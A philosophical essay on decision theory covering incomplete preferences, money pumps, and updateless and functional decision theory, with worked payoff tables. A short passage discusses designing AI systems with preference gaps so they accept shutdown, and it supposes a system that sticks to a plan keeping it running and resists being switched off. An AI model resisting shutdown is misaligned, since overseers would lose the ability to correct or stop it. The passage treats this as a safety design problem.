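| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | All dominated plans | Trees where what the agent plans to do after an event doesn't affect the event's probability |
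| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | All dominated plans | Trees with chance events of any kind |

The decision trees are finite, and the agent knows which tree it faces. Its preferences are stable, and it has precise probabilities but may have several utility scales. Under uncertainty, a plan counts as dominated if the agent prefers the lottery that another available plan yields. A resolute agent that starts with an acceptable plan also avoids dominated plans.

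The result for sophisticated choice is the most general, since it also covers cases in which somebody predicts what the agent will do later. But Strong Maximality without the tie-breaker isn't enough for this result. The earlier agent prefers W to X, is indifferent between X and Y, and can't compare W with Y. Suppose it also prefers Y to Z and can't compare W with Z. It can take Z now or move on to a choice among W, X and Y. Reasoning backwards, it predicts that it would take W, so it compares Z only with W. Because there is a gap between the two, it may take Z, even though it could have had Y. Dynamic Strong Maximality rules this out.

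### What the rule needs

The graduate needs memory in the souring tree, because if she forgets that she was once offered A+, she has no reason to refuse A. In the sweetening tree, she needs foresight. She doesn't need a lock or a prior commitment in either tree. Even if she first thinks about her plan while holding B in the souring tree, she can look back, see that she gave up A+, and refuse A.

Her choices also have to depend on her past. A friend with the same preferences who had held B from the start could accept an offer of A, but the graduate must refuse it, even though they have identical options ahead of them. This violates Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only what lies ahead should matter.

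Chance events can require an agent to plan from the prior. Suppose a fair coin toss determines which choice the graduate faces, and let B+ be the poet's life with slightly more pay, scoring 2 and 9. After heads she chooses between A and B+, and after tails between B and A+. Her preferences have a gap between the two options in both cases, so if she decides only after the toss, she may choose A on heads and B on tails.

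| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected pay | Expected fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the raises | A | B | 3 | 5.5 |
| With the raises | B+ | A+ | 4 | 5.5 |

Before the toss, the plan with the raises is better because it gives her the same chances of law and poetry, with more pay in both. But if the coin lands heads, she can't see anything wrong with choosing A, because A also belongs to an acceptable plan, which is to choose law whichever way the coin lands. To avoid the plan without the raises, she has to make both choices together and remember what she planned for the other side of the coin.

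Some philosophers deny that she must prefer the plan with the raises, because she knows that, however the coin lands, it won't give her an outcome she prefers to the one she would otherwise have had. Francis and Gustafsson reply that she should care about pay and fulfilment themselves, not about whether one outcome beats another overall. Neither plan is better for fulfilment, since the plan with the raises loses on tails what it gains on heads, and the plan with the raises pays more.

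In all these cases, the graduate follows her plan without acting against a strict preference she has at the time. That makes her steadfastness easier to defend than that of the agents with complete preferences. Jaffray's resolute agent and the discounting agent could keep to their plans only by choosing something they liked less at the time. The graduate uses her earlier options only to decide between two things when she prefers neither to the other.

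Gustafsson objected to this kind of policy because departing from a plan seems harmless if the agent doesn't prefer to follow it. But in the souring tree, swapping B for A completes a plan that leaves the agent without the raise, even though the swap looks harmless when those are her only options.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson nevertheless claims to have a compelling money-pump argument that rational preferences have no gaps. He first assumes that if there is a gap between A and B, and making A slightly worse doesn't close it, then some way of making B slightly worse doesn't close it either. He argues that whatever makes two options hard to compare should still do so when either one is made slightly worse. This assumption lets him build a souring tree for any gap.

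The next premise is Decision-Tree Separability. When the graduate holds B and can swap it for A, she has a preferential gap between them, so neither choice seems irrational. This step fails under Thornley's rule because she has turned down A+.

Even if one accepts the step, it shows only that she may lose the raise, whereas Gustafsson's general principle rules out preferences that force an agent to act irrationally. To build a money pump that forces a loss, he adds a principle of caution, under which an agent should avoid a later choice that could leave it worse off but not better off. Critics find this implausible when the agent fully controls the later choice. If the graduate knows that she'll refuse A, she has no reason to pay to avoid the offer. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular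 preferences.

The argument therefore gives an agent with gaps a reason to look back at its earlier options, but no reason to close the gaps unless looking back is irrational. An agent that considers only the options still ahead can't use Thornley's rule, so the souring tree remains a risk for it.

### Contracts that close the gaps

Thornley is interested in gaps because he wants to design AI systems that let people shut them down. He argues that if a system has gaps in its preferences between shutting down at different times, it won't give anything up to influence the timing.

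Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that gaps in an agent's preferences won't last, because the agent does better by committing in advance to more complete preferences. They imagine the agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and a veto. In their example, John and David are sharing a pizza, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about anchovy.

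| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they share a pizza on 100 evenings. On 20, they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 80 they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David loses, because they swap away his favourite, anchovy, on 80 evenings. But if John gives up his veto and David allows each swap with probability 1/4, both gain.

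| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 120 | 260 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 80 | 260 | 220 |
| John gives up his, David lets 1 in 4 through | 0 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 280 |

The odds keep the expected number of anchovy pizzas at 80, so the only overall change is that 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell claim that whenever an agent prefers A to B and has gaps between each of them and some third option C, it can randomise over ways of completing its preferences so that probability moves from B to A. In their view, an agent can gain more from such contracts unless its preferences fit a utility function.

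Thornley replies that the gain comes from a bad rule for using the vetoes. The committee refuses every swap that one member dislikes, without considering what might come next. If it has mushroom and knows that it can swap first to anchovy and then to pepperoni, the Caprice Rule already requires it to make at least the first swap. The same reply applies to the 100 evenings if the committee compares whole plans and can randomise. Always using both vetoes is worse for both members than the mixed agreement, so they would discard that plan before the first evening.

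Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their committee is shortsighted when it trades but farsighted when it signs the contract. They suggest that this combination could still arise if a designer, or a process like evolution, fixes the preferences of an agent that will later act shortsightedly. Thornley accepts that such a designer may have a reason to close gaps, but points out that an agent wouldn't close them for itself. If the agent sees the better series of swaps, it can choose that series without changing its preferences, and if it doesn't see the series, it has no motive to change them.

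Even the designer needs to know which offers are likely. Suppose a myopic agent must choose between A and B. In half of all cases, choosing B would bring a later offer of A+, and in the other half, choosing A would bring a later offer of B+. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, the probability that it misses an improved version of what it chose is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5. This doesn't depend on *p*, so the designer can't reduce it by making the agent always choose A or always choose B.

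### Lotteries or final outcomes

Wentworth objected that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which offers it will get. Suppose the graduate has A and can swap it for B, with a 50 per cent chance of then being able to swap B for A+. If she would take A+, the first swap gives her an even chance of A+ or B. Its expected scores are 3.5 for pay and 5.5 for fulfilment, compared with 5 and 2 for A. She still has a preference gap between the swap and A, so Thornley allows her to keep A.

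A critic in the same exchange argued that keeping A is dominated. If the offer comes, the agent could have had A+, which is better than A. If it doesn't, she could have had B, which isn't worse than A. On this view, one should compare final outcomes state by state instead of asking whether the agent prefers one lottery to another.

Thornley answers that "not worse" is too weak when preferences have gaps. If the offer doesn't come, B isn't at least as good as A for the agent, because she can't compare them. Francis and Gustafsson use three gambles over three equally likely states to show that the critic's test also leads to circular preferences.

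| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 is better than G2 in the first state, and there is a gap between them in the other two, so G1 dominates G2 by the critic's test. By the same reasoning, G2 dominates G3 and G3 dominates G1. An agent choosing among them would therefore follow a dominated plan, by this test, whatever it did. Since all three gambles offer the same chances of the same outcomes, it makes more sense to say that the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. The critic's test is therefore too strict for agents with gaps, and Thornley is right to compare the lotteries.

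### Acting as if the gaps had closed

The critic later accepted that the Caprice Rule avoids the money pumps, but suggested that we can't tell an agent using it from one with complete preferences. Once the graduate has swapped A+ for B, she refuses A, just as she would if she preferred poetry. Some utility function will always fit her choices.

Thornley and Petersen reply that this utility function wouldn't fit what the agent might do elsewhere, since she may take A+ if she faces the same three options again. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule walks towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay. The two sides are answering different questions, because one utility function can explain a single series of choices without explaining the agent's whole pattern of choice.

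Wentworth thinks a system's actual behavior is what matters for shutdown. If the system first picks a plan that keeps it running and then sticks to that plan, it may resist people who try to switch it off. Petersen agrees that preference gaps alone don't guarantee that a system will accept shutdown, and points out that Thornley's proposal includes other requirements.

Gaps can also close in practice when the agent meets options it hadn't thought of. Suppose the graduate knows only of A+ and B, chooses B, and then gets an unexpected offer of A. She must refuse it because she gave up A+, so the choice between A and B, which would have been open, is now settled. Petersen proves that this can't happen without new options, at least in trees without chance events. If new options do appear, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many outcomes as it has groups of options, where it can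 compare any two options within a group but none across groups. The graduate has two such groups, law and poetry.

Many gaps don't divide options so neatly. John and David both like sausage best, so they can compare it with mushroom and anchovy, but they can't compare those two with each other. Petersen's bound doesn't apply to their pizzas, and if they can get sausage, they have no free choice.

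Thornley also concedes that an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps. If the graduate came to prefer law to poetry, she would choose A over B, and nothing in her present preferences counts against that. The philosopher Tim L. Williamson argues that closing a gap often leads to other choices that look bad from the agent's present point of view, which would give it a reason to resist closing the gap. Thornley had not been convinced by the short version of that argument. He considered training an AI system to value its own pattern of preferences, but didn't want to rely on it.

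## Choosing a whole plan from the prior when others predict the choice

An agent that has complete and stable preferences, remembers perfectly and updates correctly can still lose by working out its plan afresh if someone predicts what it will do. In the earlier umbrella example, the two forecasts were equally likely, and the best plan, worth 7, was to take the umbrella only after a forecast of rain. In a new version, a neighbour predicts the agent's choices without error. After a dry forecast, she gives the agent a present worth 5 if it would have left the umbrella at home after a forecast of rain.

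| Plan | Worth after a rain forecast | Worth after a dry forecast | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave it | 2 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 7.5 |
| Take it only after a rain forecast | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Take it only after a dry forecast | 2 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6.5 |
| Always take it | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An agent that chooses afresh after hearing a rain forecast takes the umbrella, because taking it yields 6, leaving it yields 2, and no present can arrive that day. It therefore carries out the plan worth 7 instead of the one worth 7.5. The proof that recomputing is safe assumes that each act affects only one term of the sum, whereas here the act after a rain forecast affects both. Leaving the umbrella lowers the payoff after a rain forecast by 4 and raises the payoff after a dry forecast by 5, but an agent that has already heard the rain forecast considers only the loss of 4.

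### The updateless procedure

An updateless agent gets the 7.5. Its procedure has four steps:

1. List every plan.
2. Work out each plan's expected utility by the prior, counting everything that depends on the plan, including other people's predictions of it.
3. Pick the plan with the highest expected utility.
4. After making an observation, do what that plan prescribes for it.

If *U*(*s*, π) is the payoff in state *s* to an agent that follows the plan π throughout, the second step is

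*EU*(π) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, π), summed over all states *s*.

The agent finds the plan π* that maximizes this sum, and after observing *o* it does π*(*o*). It uses the observation only to look up an act, and never removes the states that the observation has ruled out.

Wei Dai's original version is more general. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he writes each problem as a short computer program that calls the agent's decision procedure, sometimes more than once. In a program for the umbrella, the agent's own choice would be one call, and the neighbour's prediction another call to the same procedure with "rain" as the input. Both calls must return the same answer, so the prediction depends on the plan although no signal passes from the agent to the neighbour. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formalises this by replacing the prior over states with a function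 that takes a plan and a possible history of the world, and gives the probability that this history would occur if the agent followed that plan. Dai calls this function the agent's "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works.

When nobody predicts the agent, the procedure leads to the same choices as conditionalisation. Dai's example is an urn with 5 red and 5 white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability *q* that the next ball will be red, and scores log *q* if it is and log(1 − *q*) if it isn't. The answer a plan prescribes after one red ball affects the score only in orders of drawing that begin with red. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those orders, so the best answer is 4/9, which is what an agent that conditionalises would say.

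### From separate acts to whole plans

In Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent made an observation and then compared the acts open to it there, judging each by the prior, without first listing plans. That is enough to win the neighbour's present, because an agent that hears a rain forecast gives the loss of 4 and the gain of 5 equal weight, so it leaves the umbrella.

The old version can fail when the agent has to coordinate with itself. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and asks it to choose 10 or 20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. The agent gets the amount it chose if the two answers match, and nothing otherwise.

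| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 on both | 20 | 20 |
| 10 on both | 10 | 10 |
| 10 on one and 20 on the other | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent uses version 1.0. To value its two answers, it needs a belief about what it would choose on tails. If it assigns probability *q* to choosing 10 on tails, then choosing 10 now is worth 10*q* and choosing 20 is worth 20(1 − *q*), so 10 looks better whenever *q* is above 2/3. An agent that expects itself to choose 10 will therefore choose it on both heads and tails, which makes its expectation correct. Its plan is dominated because it gets 10 in both states, while another plan gives 20 in both.

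Dropping the observation from the calculation didn't help here, because the agent still chose each act separately while treating the others as given. Version 1.1, which Dai published in February 2010, compares whole plans, so the agent can consider changing both answers together, and it always chooses 20. In this section, "updateless" means version 1.1.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known test case comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. (Nesov's version swaps heads and tails.) The agent learns of this only after the coin has landed heads, and it will never meet the predictor again.

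Under the prior, paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 and refusing is worth 0, so an updateless agent pays. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs 100, so a recomputing agent refuses. A resolute agent also refuses, since it never had the chance to adopt a plan.

The predictor needn't be very accurate. If it is right with probability *a* about payers and refusers alike, payers expect −50 + 5,000*a* and refusers expect 5,000(1 − *a*). Paying is better whenever *a* is above 0.505.

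Refusing isn't a dominated plan, though, because the refuser does better if the coin lands heads. The argument against refusing relies on the prior, and an agent that has seen heads can object that the prior is out of date.

A dominated plan appears when the agent knows about the game in advance and can buy a way to commit itself. Suppose that before the predictor examines it, the agent can pay 1 for a device that will force it to hand over the 100 if the coin lands heads.

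| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, without the lock | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Buy the lock and pay | −101 | 9,999 | 4,949 |
| Refuse, without the lock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sophisticated agent predicts that it would refuse to pay on heads, so going without the lock is worth 0 to it. Buying the lock is worth 4,949, so the agent buys it and ends up 1 worse off in both states than if it had paid on heads without the lock. As with the saver and the bank, this counts against the agent only if the cheaper plan was available to it. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which the agent loses 1,000 if it refuses to pay, which works as a lock but costs nothing if the agent complies. He rules out every such device by having the agent learn of the game too late to set one up.

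Whether an agent wants to lock in a plan also depends on when it gets the offer, and the timing affects causal and evidential agents differently. LessWrong's entry describes a predictor that copies the agent at some moment and later uses the copy for the simulation.

| When the agent is offered the lock | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor makes the copy | buys | buys |
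| After the copy, but before the agent sees the coin | declines | buys |
| After the agent sees heads | declines | declines |

In the middle row, the causal agent reasons that nothing the original does now can change the copy's answer, so the lock can no longer bring in the 10,000. The lock costs 1 and adds an even chance of losing 100, so it is worth −51. The evidential agent still treats its own commitment as a sign of what the copy will do, and values the lock at 4,949. The usual set-up assumes this correlation, but it need not hold, as acknowledged on LessWrong. Either agent may also pay without a lock if it thinks it might be the copy inside the simulation.

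In a variant from *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, the predictor asks the agent for 100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent 10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The agent therefore can't reply that the other side of the coin no longer matters.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
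| Pay only on tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that treats its answer on the other side as fixed saves 100 by refusing, whichever side it sees. It therefore never pays and gets nothing in either state, though always paying would have given it 9,900 in each. This result doesn't involve a lock or depend on the prior.

The implications for the original mugging are less clear. A commenter under the post argues that a payer in the symmetric game still acts for its own benefit. The agent reasons the same way on heads and on tails, so if it pays now, it can infer that it would have paid on the other side and that it will receive 10,000 in the actual world. In the original game, paying benefits only an agent in a world that didn't happen. The post's author accepts that someone could consistently pay in the symmetric game and refuse in the original. He suggests asking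 for 200 on tails, so that the agent can't so easily infer one answer from the other, and maintains that the game at least refutes the rule of considering only branches that fit what one knows. I think the commenter is right about the mugging. The symmetric game proves that an agent can't always choose its answers on two branches separately, but not that it should give up money for the sake of a branch it knows didn't happen.

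### Predictors who are only human

People often predict each other, though much less accurately. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose she loses 10 if he steals and another 50 if she takes revenge. If Bob can tell that she would take revenge, he steals with probability 0.02, and otherwise with probability 0.9. Her average loss is then 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 if she plans to take revenge and 0.9 × 10 = 9 if she plans to let it go. But once Bob has stolen something, revenge would add 50 to her losses, so if Alice recomputes her choice at that point, she lets it go.

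Game theorists usually exclude threats like this by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan must still be a best reply at every point in the game, including points nobody expects to reach. Updateless choice drops this requirement, which is the counterpart of sophisticated choice for several players.

The stakes are higher in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, as described in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay 1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the agent is lying about its intention to pay. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing 1,000,000.

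| Plan | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver errs (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | −10,990 |
| Don't pay | −1,000,000 | 0 | −990,000 |

Once it is in the city, the agent is safe whether or not it pays, so neither a causal nor an evidential agent that chooses afresh will pay. If it knows this about itself, it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost certainly leaves it behind. It would give as much as 979,010 for a way to bind itself to pay. An updateless agent pays because the plan to pay is better when judged by the prior.

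The transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In the original, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, box A holds 1,000 and the agent can't see into box B. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has put 1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and nothing if she predicted that it would take both. In Gary Drescher's variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B if she predicts that the agent would take only B on seeing both boxes full. The agent now has four possible plans.

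| If B is full | If B is empty | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor errs (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave A | take both | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 990,010 |
| leave A | leave A | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| take both | take both | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 11,000 |
| take both | leave A | 0 | 1,001,000 | 10,010 |

A recomputing agent that sees two full boxes takes both, because 1,001,000 is more than 1,000,000. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves B empty, so the agent gets only 1,000. An updateless agent follows the first plan. It takes only B when it sees the million there, and it takes the 1,000 in A if the predictor errs and leaves B empty.

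Yudkowsky and Soares call this choice exactly equivalent to the hitchhiker's, and adding 1,001,000 to every payoff in the hitchhiker's table does give the first and third rows of this one. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people choose differently because the money left in the box is more vivid here, while death in the desert is more vivid in the hitchhiker's story, or because cheating the driver seems wrong after she saved the agent's life.

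The result that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of later choices can also fail when a predictor is involved. An evidential agent that can't see into B leaves A behind, because doing so is evidence that B is full, and expects 990,000. If it can see into B, it takes both boxes and expects 11,000. So it would pay up to 979,000 for a blindfold, if the predictor knows about the blindfold. An updateless agent doesn't need one, because it can follow the same plan whatever it sees.

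### Which states to use

People on both sides of these disputes claim that the other side's choice is dominated. They can both be right, because one side counts the prediction as part of the state and the other doesn't.

Suppose the predictor is infallible and the agent will take both if B is empty. The agent can plan to leave A when B is full, or to take both then too. If the prediction is part of the state, there are two states, and the second plan is better in one and no worse in the other.

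| State | Leave A if B is full | Take both if B is full |
|---|---|---|
| She predicted that the agent would leave A | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| She predicted that the agent would take both | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the states include only what was fixed before the prediction, there is one state, because the predictor reads the agent's plan and is always right. Leaving A gets 1,000,000 in that state and taking both gets 1,000, so leaving A dominates. In the other cases, one plan also dominates another, in the weaker sense that allows ties in some states.

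| Problem | Prediction held fixed | States fixed before an infallible prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | taking both dominates | leaving A dominates |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refusing dominates | paying dominates |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | never paying dominates always paying | always paying dominates never paying |
| Counterfactual mugging | refusing dominates | neither dominates |

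The mugging is the exception because the coin toss is still random even when the predictor is infallible. However we define the states, paying costs the agent 100 if the coin lands heads.

Causal decision theorists hold the prediction fixed because the agent's choice can't change what the predictor has already done. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares, defends taking both transparent boxes because this guarantees 1,000 more than leaving box A. The reviewer accepts that almost everyone who leaves A gets a million and that most of those who take both get only 1,000, but doesn't think this makes leaving A rational.

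Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we can't imagine the agent choosing differently while holding an accurate prediction of the choice fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336, which makes little sense. On their view, the prediction varies with the agent's way of deciding, so it doesn't belong in the state. They add that each way of imagining alternative choices has its own notion of dominance, so the argument that taking both boxes dominates only restates causal decision theory and can't independently support it. They acknowledge that the same is true of their own version, and they would rather compare theories by how much utility their followers tend to get.

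They are right that dominance can't settle this dispute, and it helps even less when the predictor is fallible. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, the state includes whether she errs, and an agent that takes both boxes gets 1,001,000 when she errs. Neither plan then dominates, and the case for leaving A depends on errors being rare.

Even causal decision theorists accept that, before the predictor has examined the agent, the agent's plan will influence the prediction, which is why a causal agent buys the lock at that point. Both sides therefore agree that the right states for a choice made then are those fixed before the prediction. They disagree about whether the agent should keep using those states after the prediction has been made.

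Whether buying the lock is dominated also depends on whether we hold the prediction fixed. Paying without the lock brings in 10,000 on tails only if the predictor expects it. If we hold fixed that she expects any unlocked agent to refuse, paying without the lock gives −100 on heads and 0 on tails, which doesn't dominate the lock's −101 and 9,999. A causal agent can therefore defend buying the lock much as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Ulysses, by taking its own later refusal as a fact.

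### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks which output would lead to the best outcome. For each output, it imagines that everything that depends on the function, including accurate predictions of it, changes too. A causal agent imagines changing only its own physical act.

The theory treats evidence as updateless choice does. A functional agent that sees a full box still gives an empty box a nonzero probability. It considers what its procedure should return for the input "full". If the procedure returned "take both boxes", the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left B empty, so the agent takes only B. Yudkowsky and Soares present the theory as a choice between acts, as in Dai's version 1.0, because this makes no difference in the problems they discuss. But they say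 they prefer a formulation that chooses between whole plans.

Both theories therefore differ from causal and evidential decision theory on whether an agent should first revise her probabilities in the light of what she has seen. Causal and evidential agents, as usually described, both do so. They disagree about which connections between an act and an outcome should count. Another problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, separates the two questions. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for 1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't.

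An evidential agent that receives the letter pays because, given the letter, paying implies that there are no termites and refusing implies that there are. But paying doesn't remove any termites. Judged from the start, the two plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | −1,000,000 | −1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | −1,000,000 | 0 |

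Paying is dominated in the weaker sense, and this time holding the prediction fixed gives the same result. An agent that uses evidential reasoning to choose a whole plan from the prior refuses to pay, as long as it doesn't think its plan is correlated with termites. So the evidential agent's mistake comes from updating first and then treating its act as evidence about the termites.

| Agent | Revises its probabilities first | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Counterfactual mugging | Termite letter |
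|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | yes | takes both | takes both | refuses | refuses |
| Evidential | yes | leaves A | takes both | refuses | pays |
| Functional | no | leaves A | leaves A | pays | refuses |
| Updateless | no | leaves A | leaves A | pays | refuses |

Choosing from the prior isn't enough to get the results in the last two rows. In the mugging, the causal agent that was offered a lock after the predictor had made the copy still declined, even though it hadn't yet seen the coin and so had no evidence to ignore. To act on the ex ante best plan after the prediction has been made, an agent also needs a reason to treat the prediction as depending on its choice.

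Functional and updateless decision theory give different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares use a diagram of what depends on what, like those of causal decision theorists, but they include the outputs of mathematical functions. Dai prefers something closer to evidential reasoning, according to a remark by Soares quoted on LessWrong. The agent is uncertain what its own procedure will return, and it conditions on each possible answer. The two methods could recommend different choices if something were correlated with the agent's choice but didn't depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. In their diagram, no arrow runs from the decision procedure to the lesion, so the functional agent smokes. To justify smoking, an agent that conditions on its choice has to show that the correlation disappears once it accounts for what it knows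 about itself.

Neither method is complete. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out such a diagram from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Dai's method needs probabilities for mathematical facts that the agent hasn't yet worked out, and LessWrong describes the problem of assigning them in similar terms. These gaps don't affect the problems above, because each description already states how the prediction depends on the plan.

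## Whether to follow the plan once the evidence is in

An agent that leaves box A behind gives up a visible 1,000 but usually receives a million. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case called Bomb, in which following the best plan means burning to death.

The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs 100. Taking Left is free but will kill the agent, because the box holds a live bomb. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have left that box empty. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't affect its reputation or anyone's later predictions.

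The predictor's exact question matters. If she asked what the agent would do on finding Left empty, an updateless agent has no difficulty, because it can plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment under the critique that the question is ambiguous. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor predicted what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

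Suppose that dying this way is as bad as losing 1,000,000, and that the agent takes Left whenever it is empty.

| If Left holds a bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor errs | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| take Left | 0 | −1,000,000 | −10⁻¹⁸ |
| take Right | −100 | 0 | about −100 |

The plan to take Left is better by almost 100 when judged by the prior. Once the agent is in front of the bomb, taking Left loses 1,000,000 and taking Right loses 100. Neither plan dominates the other. The predictor needn't be nearly so reliable for the plan to take Left to be better by the prior, since with these payoffs it is enough that she errs less than once in 10,001 cases. Someone who would accept no risk of burning to death to save 100 would plan to take Right, but most people accept far larger risks of death for smaller savings.

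An agent that planned to take Left and then saw a bomb ought to suspect that someone lied to it about the predictor. That doubt doesn't change the plan unless it is fairly large. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the story is false and somebody plants bombs at random in half of all boxes, the plan to take Left loses 0.0005 on average, still much less than 100.

### The case for taking Right

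MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state it is in and what each act would lead to, it should take the act with the highest utility. The agent can see the bomb, so it doesn't need probabilities. One could object that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to its evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

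The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes the same complaint about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer will publish an agent's ruinous secret unless it pays him 1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay and rarely threatens anyone who won't. The agent will never face a similar threat again. An agent disposed to refuse would probably have escaped the threat, but this one has already received it, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Schwarz thinks the agent would be insane to refuse.

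Whether an updateless agent refuses a blackmailer depends on how accurately he predicts who will pay. Suppose he demands 1 and threatens only agents he expects to pay, and that the agent would lose 1,000 if exposed. If he misjudges one agent in 100, a plan to refuse loses 10 on average and a plan to pay loses 0.99, so an updateless agent pays. If he misjudges one in 10,000, refusing loses 0.10 and paying loses almost 1, so it refuses, even on the rare occasion when he threatens it by mistake. Schwarz objects to refusing on that occasion, but admits that neither side can prove the other wrong from neutral premises.

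### What defenders of the plan reply

Abram Demski, in comments under MacAskill's critique, compares the agent in Bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. Of a trillion trillion agents that plan to take Left, about one burns to death and the others each save $100. On this view, Guaranteed Payoffs should apply only when the agent was certain from the start, and the predictor's error rate in Bomb means that the agent wasn't.

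The comparison is a good defence of the plan, but the agent in Bomb can still take Right, whereas the gambler can't take back a lost bet. Demski has shown why it was right to plan on taking Left, and MacAskill can agree. Before the prediction, even an agent that recomputes would pay almost 100 for a device that forced it to take Left.

MacAskill also argues that judging acts by the prior gives absurd advice in ordinary life. Someone who expected to like avocado sandwiches more than hummus ones, but has since tried both and prefers hummus, would have to order avocado. Demski answers that a plan can respond to what the agent learns. Even judged by the prior, the plan "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "order avocado", so an updateless agent orders hummus.

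Dai accepts that one version of the Bomb objection works for people. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent in front of a bomb, so the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. An agent that cares only about what happens to itself takes Right, because it survives if it is real, and if it is a simulation it ends after the choice either way. Dai's theory can't express that kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anybody in them as "me". Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes. Dai answered that such a person could say they never did so, and that he wasn't sure how to reply to this.

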